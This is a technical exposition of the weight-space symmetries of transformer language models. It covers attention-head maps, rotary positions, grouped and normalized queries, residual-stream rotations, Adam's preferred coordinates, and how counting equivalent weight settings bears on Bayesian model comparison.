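The query bias affects attention because its term, b_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ, varies with j. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) notes that the weight matrices can reproduce this term if x has a constant component in some direction.

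The value bias contributes Σ_j a_ij b_V W_O to the head's output. The proportions a_ij add up to 1, so this is b_V W_O, the same vector at every position. One can therefore add any vector c to b_V and subtract c W_O from the layer's output bias without changing the layer's output, which gives another d_h free dimensions per head. In a layer with an output bias, the value bias doesn't allow the layer to compute any additional functions, although Namazifar and colleagues argue that it has a more prominent role than the query bias.

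Both arguments fail for some recent models that change the softmax. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash add a learned number for each head to the softmax denominator. The proportions then add up to less than 1, by an amount that varies with the input. As a result, raising all the scores by the same amount raises the total attention, and the value bias no longer contributes a constant vector.

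### When these are the only symmetries

*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo et al., 2024) proves the earlier theorem for attention layers without biases, rotary positions or a mask. The theorem's symmetries are the invertible maps and the head permutations. It assumes full-rank head matrices, distinct query-key products within each layer, and a head dimension no larger than the model's width.

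The proof has the same outline as the one for tanh networks with one hidden layer. It first shows that heads are linearly independent. If

softmax(X A_1 Xᵀ) X B_1 + … + softmax(X A_H Xᵀ) X B_H = 0

for every sequence X, and the matrices A_1, …, A_H are all different, then every B_i is zero. Now suppose two layers compute the same function, and subtract one from the other. If some head's query-key product had no match in the other layer, its value-output product would have to be zero, contradicting the assumption about rank. The heads therefore pair off, with equal query-key products and equal value-output products. The last step is a fact from linear algebra: any two ways of factoring a matrix of rank d_h through d_h dimensions differ by an invertible d_h × d_h matrix.

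The query-key products have to be distinct because two heads with the same product behave like one head of twice the dimension. For any d_h × d_h matrix M, adding M W_O2 to W_O1 and subtracting W_V1 M from W_V2 leaves their combined output unchanged. Permuting heads and applying maps within single heads can't produce this change.

The theorem extends to the masked attention of language models, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The last position attends to every position, so the mask doesn't change its output. Without position information, moving a token to the end doesn't change an unmasked layer's output for that token. So if two masked layers agree on every input, they also agree when the mask is removed.

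*Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (Wang and Wang, 2026) derives the same set of symmetries by a different route. It assumes that the weight matrices have full column rank and that a condition called head-wise attention controllability holds. The proof first finds all the infinitesimal symmetries, then shows that equivalent layers must have the same attention proportions up to the order of the heads, and finally that the query-key maps and the value-output maps must act independently. In tests on GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, the symmetries preserved the outputs to machine precision, while other transformations caused large errors. Such tests can't rule out further symmetries, so the claim that the set is complete rests on the proof.

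Wang and Wang also state that the symmetry group of a complete model is the product of its layers' groups. This product leaves out symmetries that must change all the layers together, which transformers also have. For example, one can reorder the coordinates of the residual stream if the embeddings, the normalization parameters and every matrix that reads from the stream or adds to it change to match. According to Tran, Bui and colleagues, there was still no complete list of symmetries for deep transformers in June 2026.

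### Rotary positions

GPT-2 represents position by adding a vector to each token's embedding. This changes the input to the attention layers but not the formula for the scores, so the symmetries stay the same. Tran, Bui and colleagues make this argument for the sinusoidal position vectors of the original transformer.

Rotary positions act inside the score. They divide the d_h coordinates of each query and key into pairs and, at position i, turn pair p by an angle of iφ_p. The frequencies φ_p differ from pair to pair. Writing R_n for the matrix that performs all these turns at position n, the score becomes

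s_ij = x_i W_Q R_(i−j) W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ / √d_h,

because turning the query by its position and the key by its own leaves only the difference. After the change of weights from W_Q to W_Q A and from W_K to W_K (A⁻¹)ᵀ, the middle of this formula is A R_(i−j) A⁻¹. For the scores to survive, this must equal R_(i−j) at every distance, so A has to commute with all the position rotations.

Suppose the distance between the tokens in the example turns the key clockwise by a quarter turn relative to the query. The key (3, 1) becomes (1, −3), and its score with q = (1, 2) is −5. Turning both vectors by a quarter turn first, as before, leaves the score at −5. But if we first scale the entries of q by 2 and 1/2 and those of k by 1/2 and 2, q becomes (2, 1) and k becomes (1.5, 2). The position rotation then turns k into (2, −1.5), and the score is 2.5. Doubling both entries of q and halving both entries of k would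 have kept the score at −5.

We can find all the matrices that commute with every R_n by treating each pair of coordinates as one complex number. R_n multiplies the p-th number by a complex number of length 1 and angle nφ_p. When the frequencies are all different, a commuting matrix can't mix the pairs. It can only multiply each pair by its own fixed nonzero complex number, which rotates and scales the plane. *Power law graph attention* (2026) notes that the algebra is classical, and Tran, Bui and colleagues, Yao and colleagues, and Wang and Wang all arrive at this result for rotary attention.

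With rotary positions, a head has d_h/2 angles and d_h/2 scales, so the dimension of its query-key symmetry falls from d_h² to d_h, or from 16,384 to 128 when d_h = 128. Wang and Wang (2026) give the same reduction in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*. Minimizing the squared weights also fixes the scales, because it gives the query and key weights of each pair equal sums of squares. This leaves only 64 angles, which Bento and Seabra judged too few to help with compression, so they left the queries and keys unchanged. The value-output symmetry keeps its full dimension because rotary positions aren't applied to the values.

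Even this reduced symmetry can change the cosine similarity of two keys, because the scale can differ between pairs of dimensions. Yao and colleagues' objection to KeyDiff therefore also applies to rotary models.

With rotary positions, changing the key bias can also change the function. The key-bias term in the attention score becomes (x_i W_Q + b_Q) R_(i−j) b_Kᵀ, which now depends on the key position j. Qwen2.5 combines key biases with rotary positions, so its key biases affect the function.

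Tran, Bui and colleagues proved that a rotary layer has no symmetries beyond these plane rotations and scales, the value-output maps and the head permutations. The proof assumes that all four matrices in each head have rank d_h, that no two heads have the same scores at every distance, and that no head's score matrix vanishes at any distance. It treats the case i = j separately because, when a token attends to itself, the score x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_iᵀ depends only on the symmetric part of W_Q W_Kᵀ. The proof recovers the antisymmetric part from the scores at other distances.

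They conclude that rotary attention can represent a strictly larger class of functions than ordinary attention, and suggest this as a reason for its popularity. Its functions do form a family of higher dimension, because fewer of its weights are redundant, but that family doesn't contain all the functions of ordinary attention. A rotary head's scores always depend on distance unless they are all zero, although the pairs that turn slowly contribute scores that barely change over short distances.

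If several pairs turn at the same frequency, A can mix them, which makes the symmetry group larger. Coordinates that don't turn at all are an extreme case, because A can be any invertible map on them. The Pythia models apply rotary positions to only a quarter of each head's coordinates, so a head with d_h = 64 has 8 turning pairs and 48 fixed coordinates. Its symmetry group has 48² + 16 = 2,320 dimensions, more than half of the original 4,096.

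Li and Shen learned symmetry transformations that lower the loss barrier between two networks. Leaving out the query-key maps raised the final barrier by 0.15 for an image transformer without rotary positions, but by less than 0.01 for the 160-million-weight Pythia model. Leaving out the value-output maps raised it by 0.35 for the image transformer and 0.19 for Pythia. Pythia still has most of its query-key freedom despite its rotary positions, so they may not explain why its query-key effect is so small.

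### Shared keys and normalized queries

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. Multiplying the shared key matrix by (A⁻¹)ᵀ affects every head in the group, so all their query matrices must be multiplied by the same A. Likewise, the shared value matrix and all the corresponding output matrices use a single B. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* states that, for rotations, the layer has one independent query-key rotation per group instead of one per head. Multi-query attention has only one because all the heads share one key matrix. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) follows the same rule when aligning two models, fitting one query-key rotation to each group. If the model also uses rotary positions, the shared query-key map must also commute with the position rotations.

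Grouping also restricts how the heads can be reordered. Query heads can change places within a group, and whole groups can change places, but a single head can't move to a group with a different key matrix. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 has 32 query heads in 8 groups of 4, so each layer has (4!)⁸ × 8!, or about 4.4 × 10¹⁵, possible orderings, compared with 32!, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, without groups.

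Qwen3 and Gemma 3 also normalize the queries and keys before applying rotary positions. They divide each query and key by its root mean square and multiply the entries by learned gains, which all heads in a layer share. A general invertible map changes the root mean square by a different factor for each input, so no fixed change elsewhere can compensate. In the example, dividing by the root mean squares turns the score of 5 into 1.41, but after the scaling by 2 and 1/2, the normalized score is 1.79.

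Rotations preserve the root mean square, but the gains applied next generally differ within a pair, so rotating a pair by an arbitrary angle before applying them isn't the same as rotating it afterward. Within one head, a half turn still works because it only flips the sign of both coordinates.

With normalization, multiplying a query matrix by a positive number no longer changes the scores, even if the key matrix stays the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that the formula includes to avoid division by zero. The same is true of each key matrix. Weight decay can therefore shrink these matrices without changing the function, and the balance condition W_Qᵀ W_Q = W_Kᵀ W_K no longer describes a minimum. Multiplying both query gains of a pair by a number and dividing both key gains by it also leaves the scores unchanged, which adds one dimension of freedom per pair for the whole layer.

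The table compares these designs, ignoring biases, for a layer with 32 query heads of dimension 128. Where heads share key matrices, we assume 8 key matrices. The models named are examples of each design, but some have different sizes.

| Design | Open models | Dimension of the query-key symmetry per layer |
|---|---|---:|
| Position vectors added to the input | GPT-2 | 524,288 |
| Rotary positions on a quarter of the coordinates | Pythia | 295,936 |
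| Rotary positions on all coordinates | Llama 2 7B | 4,096 |
| Rotary positions and shared keys | Llama 3, GPT-OSS | 1,024 |
| Rotary positions, shared keys, and normalized queries and keys | Qwen3, Gemma 3 | 104 |

The last figure is made up of 32 scales for the query matrices, 8 for the key matrices and 64 for the gains. SmolLM3 leaves rotary positions out of every fourth layer, and in those layers each group of heads can again use any invertible map. In all these models, the value-output symmetry still allows any invertible map for each value matrix. With 8 shared value matrices of dimension 128, this symmetry has 131,072 dimensions per layer, far more than the query-key symmetry in a layer that uses rotary positions throughout.

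## Rotating the residual stream

Each transformer block reads a normalized copy of the residual stream through one set of matrices and adds its result back through another. Rotating the stream's coordinates and adjusting all of these matrices to match leaves the model's outputs unchanged. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al.) introduced this rotation as a step in compressing language models.

Take RMSNorm without learned gains, and let R be a d × d rotation. The vectors x and xR have the same length, so they also have the same root mean square, and

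RMSNorm(xR) = RMSNorm(x) R.

For example, (1, 7) has root mean square 5 and normalizes to (0.2, 1.4). A quarter turn takes (1, 7) to (−7, 1), which normalizes to (−1.4, 0.2), the quarter turn of (0.2, 1.4).

The matrices that write to the stream are the embedding W_E, each head's W_O and each feed-forward block's W_out. The matrices that read from it are W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_in (both input matrices in a gated block) and the unembedding W_U. Now replace them by

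W_write′ = W_write R,  W_read′ = Rᵀ W_read,

and multiply any position vectors and output biases by R as well. A token's embedding changes from x to xR. Its query is RMSNorm(x) R Rᵀ W_Q, the same as before, and so are its keys, values and hidden activations. The block's update u becomes uR, so the stream after the addition is xR + uR = (x + u)R. This repeats at every layer until W_U′ cancels the rotation at the end.

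A general invertible matrix A can't replace R. RMSNorm(xA) would have to equal RMSNorm(x)B for some fixed matrix B, so A must change the length of every vector by the same factor. This means A is a rotation times a number. Li and Shen list this scaling as a symmetry. Multiplying every writing matrix by c > 0 has no effect because the normalization divides c out.

### Gains and LayerNorm

Most models multiply the normalized vector by learned gains, which form a diagonal matrix D. With gains of 2 and 1, a quarter turn still works if the two gains are swapped, but a 45-degree turn doesn't, because the required gains would depend on the input. For the input (1, 7), the new gains would have to be 0.83 and 1.13, but for (7, 1) they would have to be 2.17 and 1.88.

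The matrices that come after the gains can solve this problem. Only the product D W_read affects the function, so one can multiply the gains into W_read, set them all to 1, and then rotate. One can even keep the original gains by using

W_read′ = D⁻¹ Rᵀ D W_read,

provided no gain is zero. Every rotation is therefore still a symmetry, as long as each reading matrix is free to change in this way.

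*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) derives a much smaller group, which contains only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates. The group is smaller because Sweeney also requires the gains to stay separate from the weights and the normalized vector to rotate exactly as the stream does. It would be larger only if some coordinates had gains that agreed in every normalization, and Sweeney found no such pair in five open models. This group suits data that refer to individual coordinates, such as Adam's running averages. The matrix D⁻¹RᵀD also preserves the function, but it isn't always a rotation, so it can change the sum of the squared weights.

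LayerNorm also subtracts the mean:

LayerNorm(x) = RMSNorm(xC) D + β,

where C is the centering matrix and β is the learned offset. The subtraction treats the all-ones direction differently from the others. Centering (1, 2, 3) gives (−1, 0, 1). If we first flip the sign of the first entry, centering gives about (−2.3, 0.7, 1.7), which is not (1, 0, 1). When Sweeney flipped the signs of GPT-2's coordinates independently, the logits changed by as much as 105.8, while reordering the coordinates preserved them up to rounding error.

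A rotation commutes with the centering step if it sends the all-ones vector to itself or to its negative. It then acts as a rotation of the (d − 1)-dimensional subspace of mean-zero vectors. With d = 768, as in the smallest GPT-2, this restriction lowers the dimension of the group of allowed rotations from 294,528 to 293,761.

Centering also adds some freedom, because it removes the stream's mean before any block reads it. Adding a constant to all the entries in a row of W_O or W_out therefore has no effect. Adding the same vector to every row of D W_read also has no effect if the biases absorb the change in the offset's contribution.

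Ashkboos and colleagues convert LayerNorm into RMSNorm by first multiplying every writing matrix by C on the right, so that the stream always has mean zero and subtracting the mean has no effect. They then multiply the gains into the reading matrices and add βW_read to the biases that follow. This leaves RMSNorm without learned parameters, which allows any d × d rotation. However, a general rotation moves the stream out of the zero-mean subspace, so the rotated model must keep using RMSNorm, since switching back to LayerNorm would change its function.

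### Tied embeddings

GPT-2 ties its embeddings, meaning that it uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to produce logits, so W_U = W_Eᵀ. Tying alone doesn't restrict the rotation, because rotating by R changes the embedding matrix to W_E R and the unembedding matrix to RᵀW_Eᵀ, and these are still transposes of each other.

The restriction comes from the gains in the final normalization. Leaving out the offset, the logits are norm(x) D W_Eᵀ, where norm(x) is the normalized vector before the gains. After a rotation, with new gains D′, they are

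norm(x) R D′ Rᵀ W_Eᵀ.

In an RMSNorm model whose embedding matrix has rank d, these agree for every x only if D′ = RᵀDR. The new gain matrix D′ must also be diagonal, so it contains the same gains, possibly in a different order. If the gains are all different, R can only reorder coordinates and flip their signs. If some gains are exactly equal, R can also rotate those coordinates among themselves. GPT-2's centering rules out flipping signs separately, which leaves the d! reorderings, each with or without a flip of all the signs at once.

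In earlier layers, the reading matrices can absorb the gains. W_E can't absorb the final gains, because changing it to suit the logits would also change the embeddings. Storing DW_Eᵀ as a separate unembedding matrix avoids this problem by untying the two. For the smallest GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this adds 38.6 million weights to a model of 124 million. The untied model computes the same function and its residual stream can be rotated freely, but it is a point in a larger weight space.

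Llama 3.2 1B also has tied embeddings, while Llama 3 8B has separate ones. Gemma 3 has tied embeddings, and it also normalizes each block's output and applies learned gains just before adding the result to the stream. No matrix comes between these gains and the stream, so untying the embeddings wouldn't make general rotations possible.

### One rotation for the whole model

Each head can have its own query-key map, which leaves the query-key product W_Q W_Kᵀ unchanged. The residual rotation uses the same R in every head of every layer and changes this product to RᵀW_Q W_KᵀR. Two functionally equivalent models can therefore have different query-key products in every head. Because R is shared, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* fits one rotation to the whole stream when it aligns two networks.

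The rotation has to be the same everywhere because each block's output is added to the residual stream. If the stream arrives as xR_1 and a block writes uR_2, their sum isn't a rotated copy of x + u. Ashkboos and colleagues wanted a different rotation for each block, so that they could align the coordinates with the stream's principal components at that point and delete the least important ones. To do this, they had to insert an extra matrix, R_1ᵀR_2, into the path that carries the stream past the block. The original architecture has no place for this matrix, so separate rotations are not symmetries of it. Deleting a quarter of the coordinates in this way raised the perplexity of Llama 2 70B on Wikipedia text from 3.32 to 4.60.

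Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ARO* on a randomly initialized transformer with about a million weights. A shared rotation left its predictions essentially unchanged, but giving each matrix its own rotation changed them significantly. With LayerNorm in place of RMSNorm, a shared rotation had a very small effect. The LayerNorm result probably wouldn't hold for a trained model. Centering hardly changes random vectors, because only about 1/d of their squared length lies along the all-ones direction. In GPT-2, which is trained, the sign flips changed the logits drastically.

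### Adam and preferred coordinates

Two functionally equivalent models can compute different functions after further training. Plain gradient descent keeps rotated models equivalent, because rotating the weights rotates the gradient too. Adam may not, because it scales each weight's step separately. Its first step moves every weight by about the same amount, in the direction that lowers the loss. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 4), the step is proportional to (1, 1). In rotated coordinates where the gradient is (5, 0), the step is proportional to (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates. Adam does keep models equivalent when they differ only by reordering the weights or flipping their signs.

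In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) tested this by rotating queries and keys. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47, starting each pair from functionally equivalent weights. With Adam, the paired models' outputs diverged at the first step, and their query-key products differed by 56% by the end of training. With gradient descent, the paired models differed only by rounding error. For the same reason, Adam should also separate models that differ by a rotation of the residual stream.

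Adam also seems to give the stream preferred coordinates. If the choice of coordinates were arbitrary, each feature would be spread over all of them, but in trained models a few coordinates take very large values. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) studied this in a model with 200 million weights and a width of 1,280. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates reached absolute values above 6. The paper also measured the kurtosis of the activations, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more common. It was far above 3, but a random rotation of the same vectors brought it down to almost exactly 3.

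Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause:

- **Normalization.** They removed the mean subtraction and gave all coordinates a single gain. The large values remained.
- **Rounding error.** They rotated the trained model, and its loss barely changed.
- **The layers' coordinates.** They trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. The large values appeared in the layers' coordinates, in which Adam updates the weights, but not in the stream's.

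When every read and write had its own random rotation, the large values almost disappeared from the layers too, and the model still reached the same loss. So the model doesn't need preferred coordinates to perform well. Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed the large values to the Adam optimizer.

*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma et al., 2024) compared optimizers on GPT-2 models. The kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp and about 3 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Like Adam, RMSProp scales each weight's step separately. The SGD model also had the worst perplexity, so this comparison can't fully separate the effect of the optimizer from that of model quality. The paper's modified optimizer, OrthoAdam, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates, is a better test because it removed the large values without harming performance.

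Some rotations do harm training. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) trained a 125-million-weight GPT-2 with Adam after a random rotation that mixed weights from across the whole network, and the model did significantly worse than without the rotation. According to *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), rotations within single layers do little harm for most layer types, but more for value and embedding layers.

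Choosing the rotation well can make training more efficient. The ARO optimizer of Gong and colleagues picks a rotation for each matrix during training, and trained language models 1.3 to 1.35 times as efficiently as AdamW. When all the matrices shared one rotation, as the exact symmetry requires, validation loss rose from 3.150 to 3.158 on one small model and fell from 3.132 to 3.126 on another.

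Among the rotated copies of a model, Adam more often reaches those in which some large features line up with single coordinates. An orbit therefore includes many weight settings that training is unlikely to produce.

### Table of symmetries

In the table, S_k is the group of all k! reorderings of k items, GL(k) is the group of invertible k × k matrices, and O(k) is the group of rotations in k dimensions. The models listed are examples. The scalings hold if we neglect the tiny constant in the normalization formula, and those involving gains also require every gain to be nonzero.

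| Change to the weights | Group | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder hidden units | S_m per layer | All transformers |
| Flip the signs of hidden units | m signs per layer | tanh networks |
| Rescale hidden units | m positive numbers per layer | ReLU models, such as OPT |
| Rescale hidden units in W_up and W_down | m nonzero numbers per layer | Gated models: Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3 |
| Reorder heads | S_H per layer | GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 2 7B |
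| Reorder heads within groups, and whole groups | S_4 in each of 8 groups, and S_8 on the groups, per layer | Llama 3 8B |
| Map queries against keys | GL(d_h) per head | GPT-2 |
| The same, with rotary positions on a quarter of the coordinates | GL(48) and 8 nonzero complex numbers per head | Pythia models with d_h = 64 |
| The same, with rotary positions on all coordinates | d_h/2 nonzero complex numbers per key matrix | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 |
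| The same, with normalized queries and keys | A positive number per query or key matrix, d_h/2 nonzero numbers per layer, and d_h/2 signs per key matrix | Qwen3, Gemma 3 |
| Map values against outputs | GL(d_h) per value matrix | All transformers |
| Change the key bias | Translations in d_h dimensions per head | GPT-2 |
| Move the value bias into the output bias | Translations in d_h dimensions per head | GPT-2, Pythia |
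| Rescale gains against the matrices that read them | d nonzero numbers per normalization | Models with learned gains, except the final normalization if embeddings are tied |
| Move LayerNorm offsets into the next biases | Translations in d dimensions per normalization | GPT-2, Pythia, except the final normalization |
| Shift a block's weights along the all-ones direction | Translations, one number per row of a writing matrix or column of a reading matrix | GPT-2, Pythia |
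| Rescale the residual stream | One positive number per model | All the language models above |
| Rotate the residual stream | O(d), once per model | RMSNorm and separate embeddings: Llama 3 8B |
| Rotate its zero-mean subspace | O(d − 1), once per model | LayerNorm and separate embeddings: Pythia |
| Reorder its coordinates and flip their signs | S_d and d signs, once per model | RMSNorm and tied embeddings: Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 |
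| Reorder its coordinates and flip all signs together | S_d and one sign, once per model | LayerNorm and tied embeddings: GPT-2 |

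## How many equivalent weight settings there are

When an architecture has finitely many symmetries, the number of copies of a weight setting θ is the number of symmetries divided by the number that leave θ fixed. Two symmetries send θ to the same copy exactly when applying the first and then undoing the second leaves θ fixed. So the number of symmetries that produce each copy equals the number that fix θ.

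For example, a layer with three hidden units has 3! = 6 reorderings. If all the units differ, each reordering gives different weights, so there are six equivalent weight settings. If two units are exact duplicates, swapping them changes nothing, so there are only 6/2 = 3. In the two-weight network with weights limited to −1, 0 and 1, flipping both signs leaves only (0, 0) unchanged, so that setting is alone in its orbit and the others form pairs.

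We call a weight setting generic if the identity is the only symmetry that leaves it unchanged. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution are generic with probability 1, so the number of equivalent settings equals the number of symmetries.

In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) count the reorderings for three networks. They give 10^3,498 for a small fully connected network with three layers of 512 units, 10^35,160 for the image classifier VGG16, and 10^55,109 for ResNet50, another image classifier. For comparison, they put the number of atoms in the observable universe at no more than about 10^82. Their first figure is slightly too low, because 512! is about 10^1,166.5 and three layers therefore give 10^3,499.6. They probably rounded the exponent down for each layer before adding.

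### The reorderings of GPT-2

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, each with 3,072 hidden units and 12 heads, and a residual stream with 768 coordinates. Its embeddings are tied, so the only changes we can make to the stream's coordinates are reordering them and flipping all their signs at once. The last column of the table gives the base-2 logarithm of each count, the number of bits needed to specify one choice.

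| Symmetry | Choices | As a power of ten | Bits |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Order of the hidden units in each layer | (3,072!)¹² | 10^112,576 | 373,970 |
| Order of the heads in each layer | (12!)¹² | 10^104 | 346 |
| Order of the residual coordinates | 768! | 10^1,884 | 6,259 |
| Signs of all the residual coordinates together | 2 | 10^0.3 | 1 |
| Total | | 10^114,565 | 380,576 |

Nearly all the copies come from the feed-forward layers. The total exponent is about twice that of ResNet50.

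This number is enormous but a tiny share of weight space. GPT-2 has about 124 million weights, so 380,576 bits is 0.003 bits per weight. At 16 bits per weight, there are about 10^(599 million) possible weight settings, and the exponent for the number of copies is about one five-thousandth as large.

Specifying the order of hidden units takes even fewer bits per weight as models get wider. A layer of width d with 4d hidden units has about 12d² weights, but specifying the order of its units takes only about 4d log₂(4d/e) bits. For GPT-3, which has a width of 12,288 and 175 billion weights, the total across all its layers is about 67 million bits, or 0.0004 bits per weight.

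The copies also make little difference to the chance of finding a network by random search. Scherlis and Belrose estimated a chance of 1 in 10^(360 million) for the region around one trained copy of the 31-million-weight Pythia model. That model has six layers, each with 1,024 hidden units and 8 heads, which gives about 10^15,900 reorderings. Counting all of them lowers the exponent by at most about 15,900, from 360 million to about 359.98 million.

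In a model with RMSNorm and separate embeddings, such as Llama 3 8B, reordering the residual coordinates is a special case of rotating the residual stream. The rotations form a continuous family that already includes these reorderings, so counting the reorderings separately would count them twice.

### Counting dimensions

A continuous symmetry gives infinitely many equivalent weight settings, so we measure the dimension of their orbit instead of counting them. The orbit's dimension is the dimension of the group minus the dimension of the subgroup that fixes the weight setting. This is the rule for finite groups with subtraction in place of division. Wang and Wang note in their geometric paper that only the identity fixes generic attention weights, so their orbit has the same dimension as the group.

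Each GPT-2 head has one 64 × 64 invertible map for its queries and keys and another for its values and outputs. With 12 layers of 12 heads, this gives

144 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648 dimensions,

or 0.95% of the model's weights. Rotations, which preserve the sum of the squared weights, account for 144 × 2 × 2,016 = 580,608 of them. Wang and Wang give a matching figure of over 1.1 million redundant dimensions for a transformer with 110 million weights.

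GPT-2 has other continuous symmetries, but they have far fewer dimensions. The key and value biases contribute 18,432 dimensions, and the gains and offsets of the normalizations contribute 36,864. LayerNorm's mean subtraction adds 111,640, because it allows shifts along the all-ones direction. Together with the rescaling of the residual stream, these bring the total to about 1.35 million dimensions, or 1.1% of the number of weights.

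The orbit also consists of separate pieces, because a continuous path of invertible maps cannot go from a positive determinant to a negative one, and a gain cannot change sign without passing through zero, where the symmetry breaks down. These sign choices add 18,720 bits to the 380,576 bits from reorderings.

*Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) gives a larger figure for GPT-2 of 1,473,409 dimensions, which is the 1,179,648 above plus 293,761 for rotating the residual stream's zero-mean subspace. The calculation applies the rotation separately to the vectors entering and leaving the stack of layers, so the figure holds only if the embeddings are untied. The paper also gives 201 million dimensions for the 65-billion-weight LLaMA model, or 0.3% of the weights, but this overlooks the model's rotary position embeddings, which reduce the query-key symmetry. Accounting for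 them lowers the figure to about 118 million, or 0.18%.

Without rotary positions, the share of redundant dimensions depends mainly on the number of heads. The two maps per head give 2H d_h² redundant dimensions per layer. When d = H d_h, this is 1/(6H) of the layer's 12d² weights, or 1.4% with 12 heads and 0.17% with 96. Van Nierop argues that removing the redundant weights would lower the cost of training and running a model, but the saving could hardly exceed this share.

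### Infinite orbits and Gaussian priors

Rotations keep a weight setting at a fixed distance from the origin, so their orbits have finite size. For example, rotating the query (1, 2) and key (3, 1) together moves their four weights around a circle of radius √15, with a circumference of about 24.3.

Invertible maps can also stretch the query by any factor while shrinking the key, so their orbits extend to infinity, as the curve ab = 6 does in the two-weight network. A region around such an orbit can have infinite volume, like the strips where ab is between 0.9 and 1.1.

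A Gaussian distribution over the weights makes these quantities finite. Its density at a setting θ is proportional to exp(−‖θ‖²/2σ²), so copies with very large weights contribute almost nothing. If a and b are independent standard normal variables, the density of their product at p is K₀(|p|)/π, where K₀ is a Bessel function that falls off roughly exponentially. The infinite strips where ab is between 0.9 and 1.1 have a total probability of about 2.7%.

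### Why the number of copies cancels

Suppose a network can compute two functions, A and B, each at a generic weight setting, and we want to know which one a random draw of weights is more likely to land near. Random initialization normally draws all the weights in a matrix independently from the same distribution, so reordering units doesn't change the probability of a region. If small regions around one copy of A and one copy of B have probabilities p_A and p_B, and there are N reorderings, then the total probabilities for all the copies are N p_A and N p_B. Their ratio is p_A/p_B, the same as for a single copy of each.

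The reorderings therefore don't favor any generic function over another. They can't explain why training finds networks that generalize well instead of networks that fit the same data but generalize badly, because each generic network of either kind has 10^114,565 copies in GPT-2. For the same reason, a comparison of how common different test accuracies are isn't distorted by counting every reordered copy separately, as Pakman and colleagues did, as long as most of the networks are generic.

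The cancellation can fail for functions with redundant weights. In the two-weight network with nine possible settings, a uniform draw gives f(x) = x and f(x) = −x with probability 2/9 each, and the zero function with probability 5/9.

For continuous symmetries, the cancellation is only partial. Under the Gaussian distribution above, ab is about 340 times as likely to fall within 0.1 of 1 as within 0.1 of 6, although both functions have the same symmetries. The sign flip doubles both probabilities, so its effect cancels in the ratio, but the effect of rescaling does not. Every weight setting that computes 6x has a² + b² of at least 12, while some that compute x have a sum of only 2, so the Gaussian puts more probability near the orbit of x.

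Even rotations leave a factor that depends on the weights. They preserve the Gaussian density, and the rotation group is the same for every function, but an orbit's volume depends on the size of the weights. Doubling a head's query and key weights doubles every length within its 2,016-dimensional rotation orbit, so the orbit's volume grows by a factor of 2^2,016.

### Comparing architectures by their evidence

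Networks of different widths have different symmetry groups, so the number of reorderings doesn't cancel when we compare them. This matters in Bayesian model comparison, which uses the evidence for each architecture. The evidence is the probability that the network assigns to the training data, averaged over a probability distribution on the weights called the prior. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, recommends comparing models by their evidence because it automatically penalizes those that are more flexible than the data require.

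Computing the evidence exactly requires integrating over all of weight space. MacKay's approach approximates this integral by fitting a Gaussian around one trained weight setting and using the Gaussian's volume. The Gaussian covers only one of the equivalent settings, so the result has to be multiplied by how many there are.

Thodberg's *Bayesian Backprop in Action* corrects the evidence for equivalent weight settings in tanh networks with one hidden layer of h units. The units can be reordered in h! ways and their signs chosen in 2^h ways, so log h! + h log 2 is added to the log evidence. The factor is 48 for three hidden units and about 10.3 million for eight. Leaving it out would lower the evidence for the eight-unit network by a factor of about 215,000 relative to the three-unit network.

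Thodberg used the networks to predict the fat content of minced pork from the light that passes through it. They had between one and eight hidden units, and most of their log evidences fell between −320 and −260. The symmetry correction differs by 12.3 between networks with three and eight hidden units, which is enough to change how networks rank on this scale. Thodberg also averaged the predictions of 12 networks with three hidden units and high evidence. The error of the averaged prediction was 6% lower than the mean error of the individual networks. When computing the evidence for such a committee, Thodberg counts symmetric copies of a solution only once, since the factor h!·2^h already includes them.

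Thodberg argues that the factor h! remains after pruning, because reordering the units of a pruned network gives another pruned architecture that can compute the same functions. Units with different missing connections are no longer interchangeable, so the factor then counts equivalent architectures instead of equivalent weights within a single architecture.

Multiplying by the number of copies doesn't account for solutions that compute different functions. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) criticizes the Gaussian approximation for representing only one of the many peaks of the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data. The approximation can therefore penalize a broad prior too heavily when that prior covers several good solutions. If the missing peaks were all reordered copies, the error would be a known constant for each architecture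 and wouldn't affect a comparison of priors.

The same constant appears in variational inference, which approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution. An approximation centered on one weight setting leaves out the equivalent ones, and *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) proposes averaging it over all the reorderings. This improves the fit without changing the predictions, because reordering a network doesn't change its function. Fit is usually measured by the average log joint probability of data and weights plus the entropy of the approximation. Averaging over N copies that don't overlap leaves the first term unchanged and raises the entropy by log N. If the copies overlap, the gain is smaller and depends on the weights, so it no longer cancels when solutions are compared.

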